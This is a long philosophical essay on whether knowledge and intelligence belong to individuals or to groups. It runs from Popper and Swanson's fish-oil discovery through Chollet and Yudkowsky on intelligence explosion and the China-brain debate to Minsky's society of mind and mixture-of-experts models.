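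If Simon was right, each newcomer learns the habit in their own head, but we have to look at the group to explain which habit they learn. His claim is about where learning happens, and it leaves open how much of the explanation is social. The learners need not be human, since AI agents have now proved theorems that nobody had proved before.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that new theories begin as somebody's guesses, rather than being derived from observations, and that criticism then removes the errors. Even learning an existing theory works this way, because a student can't copy it from a teacher's brain and has to guess what the teacher means, then correct the wrong guesses. If he is right, each person who understands a theory has had to rebuild it, so it does not pass between people as a signal passes between neurons. But Deutsch also gives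 great weight to traditions of criticism, which a person can hardly maintain alone.

Some ideas are hard to credit to any one person. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to work together on a new proof of a known theorem. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 mathematical comments, often suggesting half-formed ideas that others corrected or extended, and by the end they had the core of a proof. An individualist can say who wrote each comment but not who had the idea for the whole proof. So individualism is much more convincing about small steps than about a proof or theory made of hundreds of them.

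### A result that the medical journals implied

Karl Popper, whose account of conjecture and criticism Deutsch adopted, thought that knowledge can exist without a knower. In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, he distinguished physical objects, mental states and a "third world" of theories, problems and arguments. *Classic Text in PI* (2013) quotes him as saying that studying this third world can reveal a great deal about the mental one, "but the converse is not true". One of his examples was a book of logarithms that a computer has calculated and printed. He held that it contains knowledge even if nobody ever reads most of the numbers. Wilson (1977), in *Public Knowledge, Private Ignorance*, similarly counts a century-old discovery as part of what is known if the record survives, even when nobody alive has looked at it.

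Popper's examples show that knowledge can be stored outside any head, but storage alone is not enough. A library that held every possible string of letters would contain every true theory that fits in a book, but it would be useless because it would also contain every false one. The book of logarithms is different because someone wrote a program that prints only correct values.

The best real case comes from Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago. In Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers contract so much that circulation can stop. In 1986 Swanson pointed out that some medical articles linked the syndrome to thick blood and sticky platelets, while others reported that fish oil made blood thinner and platelets less sticky. He concluded that fish oil might help, which apparently nobody had proposed before. *Make Literature-Based Discovery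 Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines* (2025) reconstructs the literature available to him. By the end of November 1985, a title search in PubMed would have found 1,273 records on Raynaud's and 153 on fish oil. That gives nearly 195,000 possible pairs of articles, and many more for someone who doesn't already know which two subjects to compare.

Swanson called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) traces the phrase through two decades of later work. The word "knowledge" is too strong, because the articles gave good reason to run a trial but did not strictly imply that fish oil works. Similarly, influenza raises a patient's temperature and aspirin lowers it, but aspirin does not cure influenza.

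*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports such a trial with 32 patients, some taking 12 capsules of fish oil a day and others olive oil. After six weeks, the patients on fish oil could tolerate the cold for a median of 46.5 minutes before an attack, up from 31.3 at the start. Among those whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in five of 11 on fish oil and one of nine on olive oil. Patients with an underlying disease did not benefit. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, welcomed the trial as support for his method, but the support is weak, though encouraging. The researchers gave a p-value of 0.05 for the difference between five of 11 and one of nine, but an exact calculation from those counts shows that chance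 alone would favour fish oil by at least this much about 12 per cent of the time.

Swanson found the connection between fish oil and Raynaud's by accident, and a mechanical search might well have ranked it too low to notice. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* used the number of shared connections to rank everything indirectly linked to Raynaud's, and fish oil came 1,025th. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that most such indirect links between concepts are scientifically meaningless, and that only experiments can show which are meaningful.

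Before 1986, the journals contained the premises, but it would be misleading to say that medicine knew the conclusion. Unlike the worker-owned company, which could deduce a conclusion from the premises it voted on and act on it, medicine had no procedure for comparing articles that different specialists read, so nothing happened until one person noticed the connection.

### Whether a community can know

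The philosopher Alexander Bird thinks a scientific community can know things that none of its members know. Pharr explains in *Are philosophers functionally integrated enough to socially know?* that Bird's main example is the community of semiconductor physicists, whose parts work together closely enough for the community to count as a knower. In a 2010 paper, Bird listed three features of such a system: it produces statements, it has mechanisms for keeping false ones out, and people use the statements in further research or in action. Science does this through journals, peer review and laboratories that rely on published results.

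Bird imagines a Dr N., who publishes a sound result that everyone forgets. Years later, after Dr N. has died, another researcher finds the article and uses it. Bird holds that science knew the result all along. Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, objects that the community was only in a position to know it. Lackey's description seems better. If the forgotten article had shown that a common drug was dangerous, doctors would have gone on prescribing it, and it would be odd to say that medicine knew of the danger. Bird's account does handle Swanson's case well, since no journal had published the claim about fish oil for the community to know.

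Bird also uses the story of the emperor's new clothes, as Jhun (2025) notes in *Knowing Science*, a review of his book. Everyone can see that the emperor is naked, but society does not know it. The story does show that everyone can know something without it being social knowledge. But an individualist can explain what is missing without a social knower, because no one realises that everyone else can see the emperor is naked too.

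Margaret Gilbert's theory is about belief rather than knowledge. *Modelling collective belief* (1987) argues that a group can believe something without most of its members believing it. In Gilbert's view, a group believes a claim when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body. *Science as collective knowledge* (2013) explains that a scientist who has joined such a commitment must not deny the claim without qualification, and that colleagues may rebuke her if she does. A CMS physicist who privately suspects that the uncertainty of 0.24 is too small can say so as a personal opinion, but not on behalf of the team.

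This describes a collaboration with 5,154 signatories rather well. It fits physics as a whole less well, because physicists never all commit themselves to something together. Andersen (2017) asks whether whole scientific communities have such beliefs or only smaller groups like research teams. A joint commitment is also not enough for knowledge, since a team can commit itself to a mistake, and the members' sense of obligation may make the mistake harder to correct.

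Miller, in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, separates two ideas that people in this debate often confuse. Some philosophers mean that a group knows things as an agent, in the way a committee can hold a position. Others mean that knowledge is collective in the way a language is. It takes a community to produce and maintain a language, but a community of French speakers is not itself a speaker. The comparison with language seems right for most of science. It also offers a way out of Hardwig's dilemma, because Cara can know the mass of the Higgs boson through a community that has tested the result properly, even if the community is not itself a knower.

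Much then depends on how good the testing was. Miller describes four conditions that the philosopher Helen Longino set for criticism within a community. There must be public places to criticise, people must respond to criticism, they must share public standards, and nobody's gender or race may count against their arguments. Miller points out that a community can meet all four and still be wrong because nobody thinks of the right objection.

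### Organising the search

Someone is more likely to think of the right objection, or the right idea, if researchers do not all pursue the same approach. In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher used simple models to show that what is sensible for each scientist can be bad for science. Suppose ten researchers want to solve a problem, and exactly one of two methods can work. Method A is the right one with probability 0.7 and method B with probability 0.3, and each person using the right method has a 50 per cent chance of solving the problem. If $n$ people use A, the chance that somebody succeeds is

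$$0.7\,(1-0.5^{\,n}) + 0.3\,(1-0.5^{\,10-n})$$

If everyone chooses the method that is more likely to be right, all ten choose A and the community's chance of success is 0.70. If six choose A and four choose B, it is 0.97. Some researchers may choose B even if nobody believes it is the better method. Suppose they care only about a prize for the first solution, which everyone using the right method is equally likely to win. When all ten use A, each has a 7 per cent chance of the prize, while someone who switched to B would have a 15 per cent chance. People keep switching until seven use A and three use B, and the community's chance of success is then 0.96. Kitcher concluded that vanity and ambition can help a community divide its work well.

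Kevin Zollman found that communication can have a similar drawback. In simulations he published in 2007, scientists choose between an established treatment and a new one that is in fact slightly better. In each round, they try the treatment they currently think is better, then revise their opinions based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. Communities in which everyone saw everyone's results settled on an answer faster, but communities with few connections were more likely to settle on the right one. If the new treatment does badly at first by chance, a fully connected community may abandon it all at once, so nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. With fewer connections, someone who has not seen the bad results is likely to keep trying it.

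Zollman's real-world example was stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. The case shows how a prominent negative result can end a line of research, but we can't tell from one success how many hopeless ideas stubborn researchers also keep pursuing. In later simulations, limiting communication helped only when the problem was hard, for example because the two treatments were very similar and the studies were small. Otherwise, sharing everything was faster and about as reliable.

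The size of teams may matter too. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They used an index of how far a piece of work displaces what came before it:

$$D = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, $n_j$ is the number that cite both, and $n_k$ is the number that cite only its references. If $n_i$ is 60 and $n_j$ and $n_k$ are both 20, then $D$ is 0.4. A score near 1 means later researchers treat the paper as a new starting point, and a score near −1 means they treat it as a development of earlier work.

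As teams grew from one person to 50, their papers fell by about 70 percentiles on this index, their patents by 30 and their software by 50. Papers by ten people were about 50 per cent more likely than solo papers to be among the most cited, but solo papers were more likely to be among the most disruptive. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared papers the same person had written in teams of different sizes, so the pattern is not just due to original people preferring to work alone.

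The index is an imperfect measure of originality. When a paper has many references, later authors have more opportunities to cite one of them alongside it, which lowers $D$ even if the paper's idea is new. Small and large teams may also choose different problems, since three people can't measure the mass of the Higgs boson. The history of the Higgs boson does fit the pattern, since six people proposed the mechanism and thousands tested it half a century later. If the pattern is real, a government that funds only large teams might get excellent tests of existing ideas but too few new ideas.

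### How much of the individualist claim survives

The best cases for individualism are people who work alone, and few have done so as successfully as Andrew Wiles. He spent about seven years on Fermat's last theorem, mostly in secret, and announced a proof in 1993. While checking the manuscript for a journal, the mathematician Nick Katz asked about a step that Wiles then found he could not justify. Wiles repaired the proof the following year with the help of a former student, Richard Taylor. He also relied on other mathematicians, who had shown that Fermat's theorem would follow from a conjecture about a family of curves. Without their result, his work on those curves would not have proved the theorem.

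Wiles's case supports Simon and Deutsch on where ideas come from. No committee could have replaced those years of thought, and the decisive steps occurred to particular people. But in 1993 Wiles had an idea and not yet a proof, and a colleague's question revealed this. What an idea means can also depend on other people's work. In 1964 a statement about the Higgs boson was a speculation about an equation. By 2015 the particle had a measured mass, because thousands of people had built the instruments and agreed on what would count as detecting it.

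So the individualist claim is right about where the steps of thinking take place, but wrong about how a guess becomes knowledge. Still, this is far from showing that scientists are components of a larger thinker. Katz could question Wiles's argument because he understood what it was supposed to prove, whereas a neuron doesn't understand the thoughts it contributes to.

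## A nation and a civilisation as a single mind

Some of the boldest recent versions of the subcomponent claim come from arguments about AI. In November 2017 François Chollet, the engineer who created the machine-learning library Keras, published an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. In such an explosion, an AI slightly better than people at designing AI would supposedly build a better successor, which would build a better one still, until machines far exceeded human intelligence. Chollet replied that civilisation is already a system that improves its own intelligence.

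Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes the main steps of Chollet's essay. A scientist who makes a breakthrough relies on notation, computers, colleagues and earlier discoveries, so their own thinking may matter little more to the whole process than one transistor does to a chip. In Chollet's words, "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves". None of the billions of people who have lived has single-handedly designed an intelligence greater than their own. Chollet thought that civilisation might do it, but that the resulting AI would be no more able to do the same alone than one of us is.

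In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, François Chollet described civilisation as a sort of artificial intelligence that runs on a network of brains. People live too briefly to solve very long-term problems alone, so they solve them through institutions such as science. Science also improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which speed up research. But he thought its progress was roughly steady, because each improvement exposes a new bottleneck and each discovery makes the next one harder.

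Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, made a similar claim in a 2025 talk. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports his view that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, since companies, democracies, religions and cultures can do things that no person can do alone. One of his examples was the Japanese practice of kaizen, in which factory workers learned selected facts about the whole production process so that they could improve their own part of it. Kaizen is a good example of collective intelligence, but it fits poorly with the idea that people are components of a larger mind, as neurons are of a brain. The workers made improvements because they understood how their jobs fitted into the whole, and neurons have no such understanding.

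In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) apply the idea to the whole history of intelligence. They argue that each earlier leap created a new social unit that thinks, rather than better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any participant could. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. They conclude that the system "was functionally more intelligent than he was".

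This history is too simple. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees' brains, so at least one leap involved better individual brains, even if living in groups helped to cause it. The claim about primate groups is also disputed. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. The scribe example is weak for a different reason, because a process can be useful and hard to understand without being intelligent. For example, the scribe presumably didn't understand his own digestion, but it was not more intelligent than he was.

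### One mind against many

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the intelligence explosion and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that it matters little whether we think of a system as a hundred agents or one, as long as it seems from outside to pursue goals coherently. That is right for anyone who has to predict the system or defend against it. But it leaves open whether the hundred agents form a single mind, and most societies behave much less coherently than such a system.

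Chollet had also argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, citing a theorem that no problem solver can beat chance across all possible problems. A small case shows why the theorem is true. Two tosses of a coin can come out in four ways, HH, HT, TH and TT, and any rule for guessing the second toss from the first is right in exactly two of them. But this treats every sequence as equally likely, and the real world has far more regularity than that. Yudkowsky used a rule of Laplace's as an example. If a coin's bias could equally well be anything, then after $M$ heads and $N$ tails the chance of another head is

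$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After four heads and no tails, this is 5/6. The rule soon adapts to a coin biased either way, and it loses little accuracy if the coin is fair. So some problem solvers are more general than others in a world like ours, and Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence is meant to measure that generality.

Yudkowsky's best evidence was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. People had developed their understanding of the game over more than two thousand years, and even the most talented person would lose to a professional if they had to reinvent it alone. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and surpassed the best human players within three days, after about five million games. So, at least in Go, a single system could far surpass civilisation's knowledge of the game without using any of it.

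Chollet could reply that a civilisation built the program, and that Go is unusually suitable for this kind of learning. The rules determine who has won, so the program could test every idea immediately and with almost no resources, whereas a doctor who wonders whether fish oil helps has to recruit patients and wait. Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why a general AI could not surpass human knowledge of reasoning and science in a similar way. But the general systems that engineers have built since then first learned from an enormous amount of human writing, rather than starting from nothing.

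In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks like a person but much faster. A quality superintelligence thinks much better than a person. A collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds into a system that far outperforms anything that exists today. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* concludes that companies come closest to the collective kind, but that Bostrom reserved the term for systems much more powerful than current human groups.

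A thousand minds are usually worth less than one mind that thinks a thousand times faster, because some work has to happen in order. If a share $s$ of a task cannot be divided, $N$ people can finish it at most

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}$$

times as fast as one. If a tenth of the task cannot be divided, a thousand people finish it only 9.9 times as fast, even if they lose no time talking to each other. A person who thought a thousand times faster would finish it a thousand times as fast, as long as thinking was all it required.

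In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, played over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. They discussed the game on a forum, received advice from four young masters, and chose each move by vote. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky took this as an example of how little people gain from working in parallel, presumably because they can share ideas only through slow speech. In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues measured 17 languages and found that speakers convey about 39 bits a second. By comparison, some 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a brain.

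But the game was much closer than Yudkowsky's account suggests. Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into any other game. Nearly everyone in the crowd would have lost to him quickly playing alone, but together they held him off until a difficult endgame. The crowd almost certainly played better than its typical member, and perhaps better than any of them, though it did not meet the harder standard of beating the best player in the world.

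Crowds can do much worse if nobody organises them. In Crivello's example, 1.2 million people jointly controlled a Pokémon video game by typing commands, and took 394 hours to finish a game that a child can finish in about 25. The chess players had advisers, a forum and time to think before each vote, while the Pokémon players mostly sent a stream of conflicting commands.

### Chollet's premises after nine years

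In 2017, Chollet expected every AI system to be specialised, but a single language model can now write programs, answer medical questions and prove theorems. This counts heavily against his claim that there is no general intelligence. His claim about where human knowledge lies has held up better, since language models acquired much of their ability from text that millions of people wrote. Evans and his co-authors plausibly describe these models as human culture in a form that can compute.

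Chollet's premise that self-improving systems make only steady progress is harder to assess, because whether progress looks steady depends on the scale used to measure it. Yudkowsky and Crivello both objected that world economic output has grown exponentially. But exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so Chollet and his critics could partly be describing the same history on different scales. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence, but thought science was accelerating because scientists use its results to build better tools.

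A simple model shows what the dispute depends on. Let $A$ be the ability of the best AI, on a scale where each further step is harder than the last by the same factor. If research effort grows exponentially at rate $g$, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = e^{gt}\, e^{-kA}$$

where $k$ measures how quickly progress gets harder. In the long run $A$ rises at a steady rate of $g/k$. This is Chollet's picture of science, with exponentially growing resources and linear output. Now suppose that better AI also does some of the research, which multiplies the effort by $e^{hA}$. The steady rate becomes

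$$\frac{g}{k-h}$$

If $h$ is half of $k$, progress is twice as fast but still steady. If $h$ equals $k$, AI contributes just enough to sustain progress without any growth in outside resources. If $h$ is greater than $k$, progress becomes explosive. So Chollet was right that self-improvement need not cause an explosion, but he needed to show that $h$ is smaller than $k$, and the existence of bottlenecks doesn't show this.

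The writer Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the feedback loop in AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In this model $h$ would then be between a tenth and a fifth of $k$, and AI would speed up progress by only 11 to 25 per cent.

Later evidence suggests a larger effect. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the AI company Anthropic and found that its AI's capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast, thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. A lasting speed-up of 1.3 times would put $h$ at 23 per cent of $k$, close to the top of Naam's range,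 and a threefold one would put it at 67 per cent. Even the higher value is not enough for runaway progress, but $h$ may grow as AI takes over more of the research.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But other data also point to acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of it in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

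In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined how well 13 of OpenAI's models predicted unseen text from the company's code. The models' error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offered a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI fixed its problems with training larger models and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, much of the jump would be a one-off. This explanation does not cover Anthropic, where METR measured progress differently.

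Chollet also claimed that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimated how much extra labour AI must be providing if it has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. If experiments and labour contribute equally to finding better methods, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so this would take four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also become harder to find, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times as much.

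If this is roughly right, thinking was a bottleneck, contrary to Chollet's view, because more of it produced faster progress. But he would still be right that there were other bottlenecks, since ten times the labour only doubled the pace. Cotra compares the effect to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, and adds that Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved it by hiring any number of people. This matches Bostrom's distinction between a faster mind and a larger group.

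Nobody has yet fully tested Chollet's prediction that an AI will be unable to build a better AI by itself. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that people still chose research goals and checked the results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published that November, describes a similar arrangement but adds that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects. For now, companies made up of people and AI systems build each new generation of AI, which is closer to Chollet's view than to the idea of a lone machine rewriting itself.

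### Companies and states as superhuman intelligences

Companies and states can do things that no person can. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of a hospital, which can treat many more kinds of illness than any one doctor. States can also work on a problem for longer than one person's career. In the 1960s and 1970s, governments, including those of both Cold War superpowers, worked together to eradicate smallpox. The effort required vaccine factories, laboratories and people to search for cases village by village.

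AI Impacts also lists experiments that compared groups with individuals. In a 1932 study, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than people working alone, partly because members rejected each other's wrong suggestions. In a 1938 study, groups were better at solving crosswords but not at composing them. In a 1952 study, pairs and groups of four both beat individuals at a game like twenty questions, but the groups of four did no better than the pairs. So the thinking ability of a group, even a large company, does not simply grow in proportion to its size.

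Size causes some of the difficulty. *The UFAI among us*, an essay that treats companies as AIs made of people, observes that they pass information down a hierarchy well and up it badly. Suppose each manager hears from ten people but can pass on only as much as one of them reported. With five levels of managers, the chief executive hears one part in 100,000 of what the people at the bottom reported, while an instruction from the top can reach all of them word for word.

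A person usually knows what they saw last year, but a state may not. By March 2000 the CIA had information that a future September 11 hijacker had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not tell the FBI until August 2001. States can also pursue contradictory policies. For decades the US government supported the price of tobacco while warning people not to smoke. People have conflicting desires too, but few would fund both for that long without noticing.

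A comment published with the AI Impacts survey argues that companies are not superintelligences because outsiders can often spot their mistakes. When a strong chess program makes a move that looks wrong, even a grandmaster should assume they have missed something, but nobody should assume this when a company seems to make a mistake. A company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive, because traders had recognised the mistake for years but could not profit by correcting it. A reply points out that this standard is relative, so a company might still meet it compared with one person. That seems right for routine work such as running an airline, but much less so for strategy.

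Companies may also be less versatile than people. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* reports this objection from Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, but the essay itself argues that organisations are intelligent because they have preferences and great power to achieve them. A company can hire a composer and publish a symphony, but the composer wrote it. A defender could reply that a person also uses specialised parts of the brain for music, but no part of a brain could have written the symphony alone, whereas the composer could have written it without the company.

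States and companies are therefore superhuman at large jobs that they can divide among many people, but often worse than a competent person at noticing how one fact bears on another. They may qualify as agents in the thin sense that List and Pettit defend, because they have procedures for making decisions and keeping to them. Civilisation has no such procedures, and it contains governments that threaten each other and companies that try to bankrupt each other. It therefore does not meet Yudkowsky's condition of coherent behaviour, however much knowledge it contains.

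### Whether a nation could feel anything

Herbert Spencer, who did more than anyone else in the nineteenth century to popularise the idea of society as an organism, thought that a society has no experiences of its own. In *The Principles of Sociology*, begun in the 1870s, he argued that societies grow as animals do, develop specialised parts that depend on each other, and outlive their members. But in his view, an animal's feeling is concentrated in its nervous system, while every member of a society can feel. A society has no "social sensorium" where those feelings come together. He concluded that a society exists for the good of its members and has no welfare apart from theirs.

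The American philosopher Ned Block asked in 1978 what would happen if a nation were organised like a brain. He was attacking functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what causes it and what it causes, whatever it is made of. Block imagined that about a billion people, the population of China at the time, each get a two-way radio that connects them to other people and to an artificial body. Each person follows simple instructions about when to press a button, so that for an hour the nation controls the body exactly as a brain would. If functionalism is true, the nation should have the same mental states as that brain, including its pains. Block found this very hard to believe and took it as a reason to doubt functionalism.

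One reply is that brains would seem just as unlikely to have minds if we did not already know that they do. Leibniz observed in 1714 that someone walking around inside an enlarged thinking machine would find only parts pushing each other, and nothing to explain a perception. People may also find Block's nation implausible because they can picture individuals with radios but not a billion of them at once.

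David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher, gave a more systematic reply in 1995. He imagined replacing the neurons in someone's head one at a time with tiny people who do exactly the same job, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If the person's experience disappeared along the way, it would either vanish when a single neuron was replaced or fade gradually while the person sincerely insisted that colours were as bright as ever. Chalmers found both implausible and concluded that the final system would be conscious. The argument is strong, but it assumes that a rational person could not be so wrong about their own experience, and it applies only to a system that copies a brain in great detail. No real nation does this, and assigning one person to each of a brain's 86 billion neurons would take more than ten times the world's population.

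Eric Schwitzgebel, another American philosopher, extended the question to a real country in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015). Materialists believe that consciousness depends entirely on how matter is organised. Most accept that rabbits are conscious, and would accept that an intelligent alien could be too, even if it was built very differently from us. Schwitzgebel imagined some aliens whose brains are spread over detachable limbs, and others whose heads contain millions of insects instead of neurons. He argued that if such aliens talked and pursued goals as we do, it would be chauvinistic to deny that they were conscious just because their parts were far apart or were themselves living things.

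But the United States also has a huge number of parts that exchange information. It responds to attacks, gathers information about itself through a census, and makes statements to other countries. Schwitzgebel argued that materialists cannot easily find a property that rabbits and these aliens have and the United States lacks. He allowed that readers could take this as a reason to doubt materialism instead of accepting the conclusion.

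Hilary Putnam had already suggested one way out in the 1960s, when he added a condition to his own functionalist theory: nothing that can feel pain may have parts that can feel pain themselves. He wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single creature in pain. Block replied with another thought experiment, in which tiny intelligent beings build spaceships that behave exactly like particles, and these gradually replace the matter in your body as you eat and breathe. Your behaviour and brain activity stay the same, so it would be strange if you stopped feeling anything just because your new parts contained intelligent beings.

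Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory has a more principled version of Putnam's rule. Under the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that it is integrated, as measured by a quantity called phi. When one system contains or overlaps with another, only the one with the highest phi is conscious. A person's brain is far more tightly integrated than a country, so on this theory people are conscious and the United States isn't.

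The rule gives the answer most people want, but it also has an unwelcome consequence. Suppose engineers connected people's brains ever more closely, until the phi of the whole group slightly exceeded that of any one person. The members would then cease to be separate conscious beings, although each of their brains had barely changed. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch accept this consequence for two brains joined together. Perhaps it should alarm anyone who likes the idea of a global mind, because the theory implies that people could become parts of one only if they stopped being conscious as individuals.

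François Kammerer, a French philosopher, replied to Schwitzgebel with a more limited rule. Roughly, a whole is not conscious if the only reason it behaves as though it were is that its conscious members have an idea of the whole and act on it. When the United States protests to another country, officials write the protest based on their idea of what the United States ought to say. The crews in Block's story know nothing about you, so the rule does not imply that you would stop feeling. Oddly, though, it implies that you might stop if the crews found out about you and began to work together on your behalf.

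Even if Kammerer's rule is wrong about what consciousness is, the point about evidence is good. We think a rabbit is in pain partly because it behaves as we do when in pain and has a similar nervous system. When a nation mourns, its people's feelings already explain the flags and speeches, so these are very weak evidence that the nation itself also grieves. This does not prove that nations feel nothing. Still, Schwitzgebel's argument gives us little reason to worry about the feelings of the United States, though it does give us a reason to be less sure about theories of consciousness.

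### What it would mean to be a component

Calling people components of society can mean only that society is made of people and does things they could not do alone, which nobody disputes. But "component" also suggests that people exist to serve a function, and that society may replace them when they no longer serve it. The second meaning does not follow from the first, even if society is far more intelligent than its members.

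As far as anyone knows, nothing can be good or bad for a neuron as it can for a person. A surgeon can therefore remove some healthy tissue to save a patient's life without wronging anybody, since the patient who loses the tissue also benefits. When a government sacrifices some citizens for the rest, the people it harms are not the ones who benefit. John Rawls argued in 1971 that utilitarians overlook this difference by treating a society's choices like those of a single person. Robert Nozick, who disagreed with Rawls about much else, added in 1974 that no social entity undergoes a sacrifice for its own good, because there are only different people with their own lives.

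If a nation were conscious, Nozick's claim would be false and Spencer's conclusion would lose its main support. Citizens might have some duty to the nation itself, and we might have to ask whether Czechoslovakia's peaceful division into two countries in 1993 killed a conscious being. But the nation would be one more being whose welfare mattered, alongside its millions of members, and it would have no obvious right to treat them as its organs.

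Comparing society to an organism does not favour any particular kind of politics either. Spencer combined the comparison with a belief in very limited government. The biologist Thomas Huxley pointed out in 1871 that it suggests the opposite, since an animal's brain controls its muscles rather than letting each contract independently. Italian Fascists later described the nation as an organism whose life and purposes were superior to those of the individuals in it. By contrast, Evans and his co-authors want institutions in which people and AI systems check each other's power.

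Even so, their proposal shows how easily a useful idea about organisation can leave people out. They observe that a courtroom works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles, whoever fills them, and they recommend the same approach for AI agents. A court can replace the judge and still function, but it cannot swap one defendant for another, because it matters who goes to prison.

Another reason societies work is that people can disagree and leave. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that organisations discover their failures when members complain or leave. A government that stops citizens from doing either may act more like a single body, but it will be slower to find out that its policies are failing. Weyl's factory workers and the mathematician who questioned Wiles's proof were useful because they could understand the work and object to it.

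The Roman historian Livy tells a story about an early attempt to persuade people that they were parts of a body. In 494 BC many of Rome's common people left the city in protest at how the ruling class treated them, and camped on a hill. The Senate sent Menenius Agrippa, who told them how the other parts of a body once refused to feed the idle stomach and grew weak themselves. Livy says that this changed their minds, but they returned only after negotiating with the Senate, which agreed that they could have officials of their own to protect them.

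## Voices inside one reasoning model

The AI researcher Marvin Minsky described a single mind as a society, reversing Menenius Agrippa's comparison of a society to a single body. In the prologue to *The Society of Mind* (1986), he set out to show that a mind could consist of many small parts, "each mindless by itself". He called these parts agents, a word AI researchers now use for far more capable systems.

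The idea came partly from Minsky's work with his colleague Seymour Papert on a robot that used a camera and a mechanical hand to copy structures made of children's blocks (Singh, 2003, *Examining the Society of Mind*). The project took several years and hundreds of small programs with names like See, Move and Grasp. No single method worked well. For example, the robot could rarely make out an object's shape from the camera image alone, so it also needed knowledge about which objects were likely to be there.

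In an unpublished draft from 1976, Minsky and Papert wrote that none of a mind's agents has "significant intelligence" by itself. They also wrote that when people talk to themselves, the discussions "really happen" between internal "sub-persons". These claims are hard to reconcile, because a sub-person who can hold a conversation is already quite intelligent, and that intelligence itself needs explaining. Minsky seems to have seen the problem, since the *Glossary and Bibliography* of his 1986 book calls it unproductive to explain a person's behaviour by a smaller person inside. Reasoning models have revived the question, because the text they write before answering often reads like several people arguing.

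### Components, features and voices

"Part of a language model" can mean at least three things: a component of its network, a feature of its internal activity, or a voice in the text it writes.

The components with the most misleading name are the "experts" in a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, many layers contain a set of small networks and a router that chooses a few of them for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. If $x$ is the list of numbers that represents the current token, the layer computes

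$$y = \sum_{i \in T(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where $T(x)$ is the set of chosen experts, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i(x)$ is the weight the router gives it. In most layers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, the router chooses eight experts out of 256. An expert turns one list of numbers into another and cannot read a question or answer it, so it is much more like one of Minsky's mindless agents than like a specialist on a committee. The point of the design is to save computation, since most of the network stays idle for any given token.

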